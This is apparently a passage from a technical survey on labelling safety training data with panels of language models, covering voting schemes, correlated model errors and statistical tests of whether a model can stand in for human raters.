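For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's developers had several Qwen models label the unlabelled part of the training data. They combined the safety labels by voting, guided by a small human-labelled set. For harm categories and refusals, they took the most common answer. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the combined safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. This score would be somewhat too high if the developers used the same human labels to design the vote.

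This left few examples of the middle level, "controversial", so the developers used disagreement between models to create more. They divided the training data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose model on each, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, which kept the models from repeating labels they had memorised. The developers labelled an item "controversial" when the strict and loose models disagreed about it. They then split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

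The report first explains that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one trained on extra safe examples. One of these statements must be a mistake, so anyone repeating this procedure should check which ratio produces which model.

Under this procedure, the diary request is labeled controversial if changing the training mix changes its tag. The Qwen policy defines the label somewhat differently, in terms of context and application. The two definitions probably overlap a good deal, given how much the controversial items affected the guard's benchmark scores, but some of these items may just be hard for the models to classify.

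*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter method and discarded disputed items. Its dataset contains 51,000 requests and responses in 13 language settings, tagged under rules taken from AI regulations and policy documents. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each received the item and the relevant rule and had to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". An item stayed in the dataset only if at least four models called it safe or at least four called it unsafe.

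The "ambiguous" option makes this rule stricter because a model can choose it instead of guessing. An item with three unsafe votes and two ambiguous ones is discarded, even though no model labeled it safe. Giving the models a specific safety rule also narrows the meaning of the tags. An item is "safe" if it doesn't break that one rule, so a request for help reading a flatmate's diary would be safe under a rule about weapons.

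Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, kept disputed requests and responses and graded them. All of their 1.5 million items involve images, so the task is related to ordinary text tagging but not the same. Qwen3Guard chose one of its three levels, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each answered safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues grouped the resulting 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations into five levels. The highest and lowest of the five require all three models to agree.

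To decide where each disputed combination belonged, they ran the three models on two datasets already labeled safe or unsafe and calculated how often items with each combination were labeled unsafe. The table gives the results by level.

| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
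| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

About one in 15 responses that all three models labeled safe had an existing label of "unsafe". Relying on unanimous votes would miss those responses.

This approach doesn't require the models to make independent mistakes. If two of them tend to be wrong together, the unsafe rate for that combination of labels reflects it. However, every combination needs enough labelled examples, and five models with two possible labels each (safe or unsafe) would produce 32 combinations.

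The percentages also apply only to data with a similar share of unsafe items. Suppose half the calibration responses were unsafe. In a dataset where only 5% are unsafe, and the models' error rates stay the same, the unsafe share of boundary responses would fall from 48.5% to about 5%. Most items labelled "uncertain" would then be safe.

The levels are based on how likely an item is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. A mild insult that all three models flag ranks above dangerous instructions that one of them misses. The models may also disagree on items that aren't borderline, because Qwen3Guard processes only text and can't detect a hazard in the picture. Wang and colleagues store each model's original answer, so other developers can group the combinations of answers differently.

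GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o labelled each image separately. If the two labels conflicted, Wang and colleagues discarded the image instead of grading the disagreement.

### How panels compare with people

The clearest evidence that a panel of models can outperform its members comes from robotics. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether a robot's plan was physically dangerous, and used the majority vote as the label. A plan might be dangerous, for example, because it would turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Three experts then labelled a random 1% of the 13,692 training plans without seeing the models' answers, and their consensus served as the reference.

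The panel agreed with the experts on 96.0% of these plans. Its F1 was 95.65, compared with 89.89 to 91.67 for the individual models. These plans are one percent of the total, or only about 137, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement is roughly 93% to 99%. The panel's advantage over a typical member is roughly seven plans.

The models also received a hint with each task, a safety precaution written when the task was created. A labeller of ordinary data wouldn't have this hint. General models that judged a separate set of plans without it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had average F1 scores of 77 to 81. Because the plans were different, the hint may not explain the whole gap.

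BabelSafe's human check was larger and gave less favorable results. For each language setting, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20 items of each of four types, or 1,040 items in total, and collected ten ratings per item from people who spoke the language. Raters saw the risk category and the safety rule, but not the panel's label. The check therefore tests whether people and models apply a given rule in the same way, not whether people would notice the problem without being told what to look for.

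On average, 81.6% of the individual ratings matched the panel's label. The figure was 88.1% for the simplest requests but 72.6% for responses, which Zhao and colleagues had written to be close to the boundary. Taking the majority vote of the ten ratings raised agreement on responses to 82.7% (215 of 260), with five-to-five ties counted as mismatches.

Carelessness or chance can't easily explain all of the remaining mismatches. If every response had been equally hard and each rating had independently matched the label 72.6% of the time, a majority of raters would have matched the label on about 89% of responses. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that on some responses most raters disagreed with the models or the raters split evenly, even though at least four of the five models agreed. The raters weren't required to have legal training, so some may have misread the rules.

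*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three models to label data in which a model reasons about an image and a question before answering. Each item was labelled "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". On 150 test items, the majority label matched the expert label 97.06% of the time when items with three different votes were left out. Its F1 was 92.79. Unlike PlanGuard's experts, the people who decided the final labels in this test set audited provisional labels from the panel. Reviewers may accept a plausible label they are shown, so the measured agreement is probably somewhat too high.

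A single stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, did at least as well as the three-model panel on the same 150 items. Its reported F1 was 96.82, but the real difference seems to be tiny, because the accuracy figures imply seven mistakes for the panel and six for the single model. The panel's precision and recall imply that 49 of the items were harmful to some degree, and with that many, six mistakes would give an F1 of about 94. Xiang and colleagues probably calculated the two scores differently.

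A better prompt may help more than adding models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the three panel members, matched expert labels on 90.0% of 150 training items when its prompt included examples and asked for an analysis before the label. With Llama Guard's default prompt, it matched them on 62.0%.

Graded labels are harder to match exactly. Five people assigned SafeAtlas-VL's levels to 600 items, and the panel's level matched their most common choice on 52.5% and was within one level on 83.8%. In a separate comparison of pairs, people picked the item with the higher level as the riskier one 61.8% of the time when the levels were adjacent, and 80.2% when they were further apart. The scale puts items in roughly the right order, but a difference of one level means little. Wang and colleagues also report that reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 items correct, but that audit mainly checked whether the content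 fitted its image and harm category, so it doesn't show that 94.3% of the safety levels were accurate.

### What discarding disputed items hides

Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels look better. Suppose five models with independent errors label 1,000 items. Each model is right 98% of the time on the 800 clear items and 60% of the time on the 200 borderline ones. The table compares the full set with the items on which at least four models agree.

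| | All items | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1,000 | 882 |
| Borderline items | 200 | 85 |
| Average agreement between two models | 87% | 94% |
| Correct majority tags | 94% | 98% |

Agreement rises because the developer selected the items for agreement, and accuracy rises mostly because fewer hard items are left. The models themselves haven't improved. About 17 of the 85 remaining borderline items have the wrong tag, and these errors are hard to spot because each wrong tag received at least four votes.

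This selection effect also limits what a human check can show. BabelSafe's raters saw only items that had passed the four-of-five rule, so their 81.6% agreement describes the finished dataset. It can't be used to estimate the five models' accuracy on unfiltered data, which still includes the hard cases.

The effect is stronger still in PlanGuard's test set. Experts reviewed all the candidate labels and removed any plan whose label they found wrong or couldn't settle, so the original panel would score 100% on the remaining plans. A new model's score on this test set is still informative, but it is probably higher than it would be on the plans that confused the panel.

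Losing the items that split a panel may matter more for training. A guard model has to learn where the policy's boundary between safe and unsafe lies, and the items nearest that boundary are the most likely to split a panel. Without the diary request and others like it, the guard trains on obvious snooping and obviously harmless questions, with few examples of how the rule applies in between. The remaining items can still be difficult for other models. Even the guard that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task found only 49% of the unsafe responses in BabelSafe, although some of those labels are debatable.

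Xiang and colleagues trained their guard in three stages, adding disputed items after the first. The first stage used 4,625 items with unanimous votes. The second used 4,950 items with two-to-one votes to teach the guard to prefer the majority's analysis over the minority's. The third included 287 items on which each of the three models had chosen a different label and experts had picked the right one, along with 726 difficult items from the second stage. Average F1 on the four test sets was 90.9 after the first stage, 92.2 after the second, and 93.2 after the third. The later stages also added more training and used a different training method, so the disputed items may account for only part of the gain.

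Wang and colleagues also found that training on five levels instead of safe/unsafe labels produced the largest gain among the training choices they compared. The five levels may help because they show the model which items are doubtful.

People can sometimes agree on how to label items that divide models. On items where GuardTrace-VL's three models gave three different answers, the three human experts had a kappa of 0.74. People who have agreed on clear criteria can therefore settle many of the cases that a four-of-five rule would throw away. Even if a developer leaves such items out of the training data, having people label a sample of them would show which parts of the policy the models apply unreliably.

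## Why several models can count as fewer

The error rates calculated above for each voting rule assume that models make mistakes independently. In practice they often make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine can provide only about as much information as two independent models.

### Independent errors

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two possible answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy then rises as the panel grows, approaching 100%. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger panels do worse.

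If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. With five such labellers the majority is right 99.1% of the time, and with nine it is right 99.9% of the time.

### Overlapping errors

Suppose three models label 1,000 items as safe or unsafe, and each gets 100 wrong. The accuracy of their majority vote depends on how those mistakes overlap.

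| Where the mistakes fall | Phi | Majority wrong on | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two models are wrong on the same item | −0.11 | 0 items | 100% |
| Independently | 0 | 28 items | 97.2% |
| All three are wrong on 50 items, and each alone on 50 more | 0.44 | 50 items | 95% |
| Exactly two are wrong on each of 150 items | 0.44 | 150 items | 85% |
| All three are wrong on the same 100 items | 1 | 100 items | 90% |

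In the fourth row, the vote is less accurate than any of the models.

Phi is the correlation between two models' mistakes. It compares how often both are wrong with how often they would both be wrong by chance:

phi = (share of items both get wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates. In the third and fourth rows, each pair of models is wrong together on 5% of items, compared with the 1% expected by chance, so phi is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.44.

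A formula from survey statistics converts the average phi over all pairs into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of models:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi)

At a phi of 0.39:

- three models: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) ≈ 1.7
- five models: 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) ≈ 2.0
- nine models: 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

However many models a developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 unless the new ones lower the average phi.

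The number of effective votes measures how noisy a panel's average is. The average of nine models with 2.2 effective votes varies as much as the average of 2.2 independent models would. This number doesn't determine how often the majority is right. The panels in the third and fourth rows of the table both have 1.6 effective votes, but the majority is right on 95% of items in one panel and 85% in the other.

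### Nine models, about two votes

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. None of these tasks involved assigning safety labels. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority choice served as the reference label. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement.

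Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if its members erred independently. All models do worse on hard items, so their errors should overlap somewhat even without a shared flaw. To allow for this, Kohli simulated independent votes using each model's error rates at three levels of difficulty.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
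| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. It was about as accurate as its best member on MNLI and clearly less accurate on the other two datasets. On MNLI, dropping any one of six models would have made the panel slightly more accurate.

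Kohli's main estimate is that shared difficulty explains 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, but this may be too low because it uses only three levels of difficulty. With ten levels, shared difficulty explained 13.5% on MNLI and up to about a third on the other datasets. Some of the errors are also debatable. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shortfall, because the models had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

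More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. If all nine models give the same wrong label, no weighting of their votes can produce the right one. The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a simple majority on MNLI and closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI. Weighting models by their measured accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other two datasets. Weights based on the correlations were unstable and lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

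Changing the prompt didn't raise the number of effective votes either. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the number at about 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Human raters had roughly twice as many effective votes, but the sampling method inflates that number. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's hundred, without tracking who had given them. In a real panel, two raters who always misread the same rule would make correlated mistakes, but shuffling the labels mostly hides that correlation.

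### Measurements closer to safety tags

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent for safety. In it, 32 newer models judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, and at least 50 people had rated each comment. The panel had 1.68 effective votes, which implies an average phi of about 0.58. A similar panel of 32 had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on Kohli's three tasks, so using more and newer models did not raise the number.

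The toxicity sample contained many borderline comments, and the five most accurate models together matched the human majority on only 68.5% of them. The models may share some errors because their standards differ from the raters'. If all 32 models have a lower threshold for toxicity than the raters, each mildly rude comment counts as a mistake for every model.

The number also depends on the definition. Li, Yu and Li calculated that about 1.5 randomly chosen people would reproduce the full human vote on each comment as closely as the models did. A different measure, of how varied the models' departures from the human vote were, gave 2.8, which is also far below 32.

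The most direct evidence that safety judges share errors comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared four judges with human labels on responses to attacks. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all items were right on only 17% to 30% of the items that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, their accuracy would have been about the same on both sets. Averaging the judges' scores did not fix the problem. The sample probably exaggerates the overlap, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so it contains many harmless responses that look harmful to a classifier.

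Safety judges can also disagree a great deal. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven of them had a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.23. But the judges came from different projects and may have disagreed because they applied different definitions of harm. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that a panel's errors are independent.

### Where shared errors come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

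Choosing models from different companies therefore only partly solves the problem. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In Kohli's panel, the average phi was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

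*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the later stages of training contribute to the similarity, since developers may use similar instruction data or train one model on another's output (distillation). But models also learn from much of the same public text before those stages, so the finding isn't proof.

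Some guard models are known to have learned from other models' labels. Wang and colleagues trained a guard on labels derived from Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, and also trained it to predict each of those models' outputs. If a developer put the new guard on a panel with Llama Guard 4, some of Llama Guard 4's mistakes could count twice. Qwen3Guard was trained partly on labels from other Qwen models, so its agreement with a Qwen model is weaker evidence than it looks.

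No study here isolates how much such training raises phi. *RoPoLL* (2026) provides a hint from general response ratings. The average correlation between 13 judges was 0.49 on two datasets with human reference labels and 0.71 on one with reference labels from GPT-4. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the source of the labels may not explain the difference.

Models can also make the same error because they are all given the same instructions. Suppose a developer intends the rule about private papers to cover text messages but doesn't mention them. Five models might all apply the rule narrowly and tag a request to read a flatmate's messages as safe. A sixth model given the same policy wouldn't help, but the developer might fix the error by adding a sentence about text messages. Some shared habits are harder to change by rewording the policy. Alloula and colleagues found that 13 models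 often kept applying the usual meaning of "unsafe" under altered policies.

### When a panel still beats its members

A panel with two effective votes still does better than a single model if its members are about equally good. In the third row of the table of overlapping errors, three models with 1.6 effective votes raise accuracy from 90% to 95%. This may also be why PlanGuard's panel did better than each of its three members. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, the average of three judges also tracked human risk ratings more closely than any single judge did. However, the gain was so small that any of the three could have replaced the panel.

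In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each with three different prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The 21 model-prompt combinations had an average phi of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single combination.

The real gain is probably smaller than those three points. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 86% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with the existing label. An audit suggests that about 2% of the final labels are wrong. The panel is scored as correct on all of those mistakes, while a single model is scored as correct only on the ones it shared.

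A panel is more likely to be less accurate than its best member when its members differ in quality, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested every possible three-model panel from a set of 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a mixed panel beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best of them scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

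Averaging scores can also hide a weak judge. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, found that one lenient judge raised the panel's average on the most dangerous responses. It recommends choosing a judge for each type of score by comparing candidates' scores with clinicians' ratings.

Whether a panel "works" also depends on what it is compared with. On MNLI, Kohli's nine models had an average accuracy of 67.5%, and the panel scored 72.0%. That was 4.5 points better than the average model but only 0.2 points better than the best one. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge.

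Both comparisons are useful, because a developer needs reference labels to find out which model is best. The best model can also change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI. Voting is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor model when there are no labels, but a developer who has them should check whether the panel is more accurate than its best member before paying for the other models.

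If a panel is worthwhile, it shouldn't simply consist of the models with the highest individual scores. For panels of five and seven, Li, Yu and Li replaced up to two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different errors. This raised the panels' accuracy on all four datasets, usually by less than a point. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new data may be smaller. Changing the prompt creates less variety than changing the model. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

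### What a unanimous vote shows

Unanimous labels are usually more reliable than disputed ones. On MNLI, Kohli's nine models all gave the same label to 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the others. If the models had erred independently, only about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong, but 9.1% (29 items) were.

Unanimity was a better sign of a correct label in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where five models labelled the behaviour of AI agents, including whether the agents' actions were safe. Individually, the models were right on 63% to 74% of items, about as often as Kohli's models were on MNLI, but they were right on 97.7% of the 86 items where all five agreed.

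| Study | Unanimous labels | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 models, 319 items | 9.1% |
| *AURA-Eval* | 5 models, 86 items | 2.3% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 combinations, 100 items audited | 0% |

The last two figures come from small samples. Two mistakes in 86 items are compatible with a true error rate of about 8%, and none in 100 with a rate of over 3%. Even so, the rates vary enough that a developer can't assume the error rate for unanimous tags on one task will hold on another.

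A developer also can't use phi to calculate how often all the models are wrong together. In the third and fourth rows of the table of overlapping errors, the models have the same accuracy and the same phi, and all three agree on 850 items. All 850 tags are right in the fourth row, but 50 are wrong in the third. Chen shows more generally that correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more models are all wrong together.

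In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. The problems had free-form answers, so the models could give different wrong answers. But when the only labels are safe and unsafe, models that are all wrong must all give the same label.

A review of disputed items can't reveal mistakes that every judge makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that such mistakes shift the panel's average without making its members disagree.

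A human check of a small random sample of unanimous tags may miss errors the models share, because these can be concentrated in a few kinds of item. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, they had wrongly labelled more than half as contradictions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the responses to several types of harmful request but were consistently wrong. If every model in a panel misapplies the rule on private papers in the same way, the panel's unanimous tags could be correct for nearly all of the dataset but mostly wrong for requests about diaries.

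## Testing whether a model can stand in for a rater

A model that makes mistakes may still be worth using if human raters would make just as many. A fair test compares the model with the additional rater the developer would usually recruit instead.

A model's agreement with the majority label doesn't show whether it can stand in for a human rater. A model that matches the majority on 86% of prompts could be as good as a careful person on one dataset and much worse on another, because the highest agreement a rater can reach varies between datasets. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) also point out that nobody has established what score is high enough to justify replacing people. Many researchers skip even this comparison with human labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on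 using models to label social science data. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation.

A non-inferiority test gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can stand in for a rater. The developer first sets a margin, which is how much worse than a rater the model may be in return for cheaper labels. The test starts from the assumption that the model is worse by more than this margin, and the model passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. With only 20 prompts, the model would usually fail. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference, so with the same 20 prompts it would rarely distinguish a mediocre model from a rater.

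### Comparing the model with each rater

Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test (Alt-Test) needs at least three raters who have labelled many of the same items. It has five steps:

1. Set one rater's labels aside.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the excluded rater.
3. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the rater's, and those on which the rater's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
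4. Test whether the model trails the rater by less than the margin. If so, the model wins against that rater.
5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose raters A, B and C label 100 prompts, and the developer sets A's labels aside. The model and A give the same tag to 85 prompts, which count as ties. B and C disagree on five of the other 15, and these also count as ties. On the remaining ten, B and C agree with the model three times and with A seven times. The model does at least as well as A on 93 prompts, and A does at least as well as the model on 97, so the model trails by four percentage points.

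Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained workers and 20 for experts. In the example, the model would comfortably beat A with a margin of 15 points but narrowly fail to with 10. The margin is widest for experts because they cost the most. For safety tags, experts may instead need the narrowest margin, since developers tend to hire them where mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that a researcher can justify, including one based on the harm errors would cause.

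The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. None of the tasks was safety tagging. The closest was answering ten questions about responses to queer teenagers seeking emotional support. Every model passed on the question about sensitivity, but all failed on four others. Passing on one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another, even when the texts are the same.

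When unsafe items are rare, the basic version of the test can pass a model that marks everything safe. Suppose only five of 100 prompts are unsafe and all three raters tag every prompt correctly. The model ties with each rater on 95 prompts and trails by five points, so it passes with a 10-point margin. Calderon and colleagues describe this flaw and offer a correction that gives each label equal total weight, under which the model would trail by 50 points and fail.

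### Comparing panels with and without the model

Another approach, used in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), is to replace each rater's labels in turn with a model's and recalculate the panel's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The paper's Statistical Turing Test is an equivalence test, so a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much, and a low p-value supports equivalence. The model passed on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a set of political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data were insufficient to show equivalence, but that doesn't prove the model differed from the raters.

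Both tests require the same people to label many of the same items, which is uncommon in crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the Alt-Test, designed AltRA-Test to avoid this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't use the raters' identities:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset, with replacement, until it is as large as the original.
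2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Calculate alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero at the 5th percentile, or roughly in at least 95% of the repetitions.

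The margin depends on how much the raters disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

For DICES-350, where human alpha is 0.20, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08. The mixed panel's alpha can therefore be as low as 0.12, but the model passes only if the loss is within the margin after allowing for sampling error. If human alpha were 0.90, the margin would be only 0.01. The test is meant to be stricter on tasks with clear answers than on tasks where people often disagree.

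Allowing a loss of 0.08 in a mixed panel's alpha permits a larger gap between human–human and model–human agreement, because one of the panel's three pairs of labels is still entirely human. Omar and colleagues derive a formula in which the panel's alpha falls by two-thirds of that gap, if the model uses each label as often as the raters do. A loss of 0.08 therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.12. On DICES-350, a model at the limit would have an alpha of 0.08 with the raters, compared with 0.20 among the raters themselves.

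AltRA-Test also handles the model that marks everything safe better. With the same five unsafe prompts and perfect raters, the human alpha is 1 and the margin is zero. Adding the model lowers alpha to about 0.48, so the model fails the test.

In simulations with four possible labels and 200 items, models that made fewer errors than the raters passed 98% of the time, and models that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on real data with known answers, a set of photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average rater passed, and none of the other 36 did. It is harder to check whether the test works for safety tags, because they rarely have correct answers established independently of raters.

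### Results on real datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't process every type of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With a default prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). When each model used its best prompt, this rose to 95 (47.3%).

Most of the datasets cover subjects such as restaurant reviews and image captions. Three are close to safety tagging: DICES-350, ConvAbuse and Measuring-Hate-Speech. ConvAbuse has severity ratings for abuse in conversations with chatbots, and Measuring-Hate-Speech has them for hate speech.

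| Dataset | Human alpha | Margin | Highest alpha with a model | Models that passed, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.22 | 4 of 11 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | 0.53 | 0.047 | 0.51 | 0 of 11 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.75 | 3 of 11 |

The ConvAbuse count comes from a comparison that used only items suitable for both AltRA-Test and the Alt-Test. Across the three datasets, models passed in seven of 33 pairs (21%), less than half the overall rate.

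No model passed on Measuring-Hate-Speech, even though its margin is wider than ConvAbuse's and the two tasks seem similar. GPT-5.6 Luna raised the panel's alpha on ConvAbuse from 0.72 to 0.75 with its best prompt, but it lowered alpha on hate speech from 0.53 to 0.42. A developer who tested it only on abuse would not have discovered the problem with hate speech.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure on hate speech is less conclusive. With its best prompt, the mixed panel's alpha was 0.51, an average loss of about 0.02, which was well within the margin. The model failed because the loss varied too much between the 300 repetitions. A larger sample might have produced a pass.

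Omar and colleagues report that about 100 items often suffice. The median number needed was 111 among models that passed with 300 items, but that excludes models that failed with 300 and might have needed more. Safe/unsafe tagging requires more items than most tasks. In simulations with two labels instead of four, the pass rate for models better than the raters fell from 98% to 82% with 200 items, and it was lower still with 100. When unsafe prompts are rare, the developer would also have to add items that are likely to be unsafe.

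### DICES-350, group by group

On DICES-350, four models passed with their best prompts: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Gemma, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, raised the panel's alpha from 0.20 to 0.22.

The number of models that passed depended heavily on the test. Nine of the 11 models passed the Alt-Test with a 10-point margin, four passed the AltRA-Test, and two passed the Statistical Turing Test. Gemma failed the Statistical Turing Test but passed a version that checked only for a loss of agreement, so it seems to have failed because it agreed with the raters too well.

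Omar and colleagues then repeated AltRA-Test within 13 demographic groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, drawing each panel from one group's labels. Only Gemma passed in all 13. The other three models failed in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups.

Omar and colleagues interpret this as a misalignment with one group that the pooled test averages out. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because all the failures were narrow and each model had 13 chances to fail, one for each group. The Latinx raters also had the highest agreement of any group (an alpha of 0.25), which gave the models a slightly smaller margin there than in any other group. Aroyo and colleagues had also found the highest agreement among Latinx raters, using a similar measure.

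The models may also have failed in the Latinx group partly because its raters were more careful than those in other groups. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. There were 22 Latinx raters both before and after that removal, so all 19 seem to have come from other groups. Repeating the test without them would help separate the two explanations. It would also be a fairer test of the models generally, since careless raters are easier to replace.

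### One label in three

Omar and colleagues recommend their test to anyone about to delegate labelling to a model. People who do this often delegate all of the labelling, but every mixed panel in the test still has two human labels.

In the earlier example, three raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, so their majority vote is right on 97.2% of items. Replacing one rater with an equally accurate model whose errors are also independent doesn't change that figure. If the model replaces all three, only one vote is left, so accuracy falls to 90% and the number of wrong tags per 1,000 items rises from 28 to 100. Using three different models would recover some of that loss only if they didn't make the same mistakes.

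The test is better suited to projects in which a single rater labels each item, because it compares the model with a typical member of the pool. A developer who wants to replace a whole panel needs a stricter comparison. DICES-350 has enough raters that the developer could, for example, set three aside and check whether their majority label or the model's label better matches the remaining raters' labels.

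### Choosing the prompt afterwards

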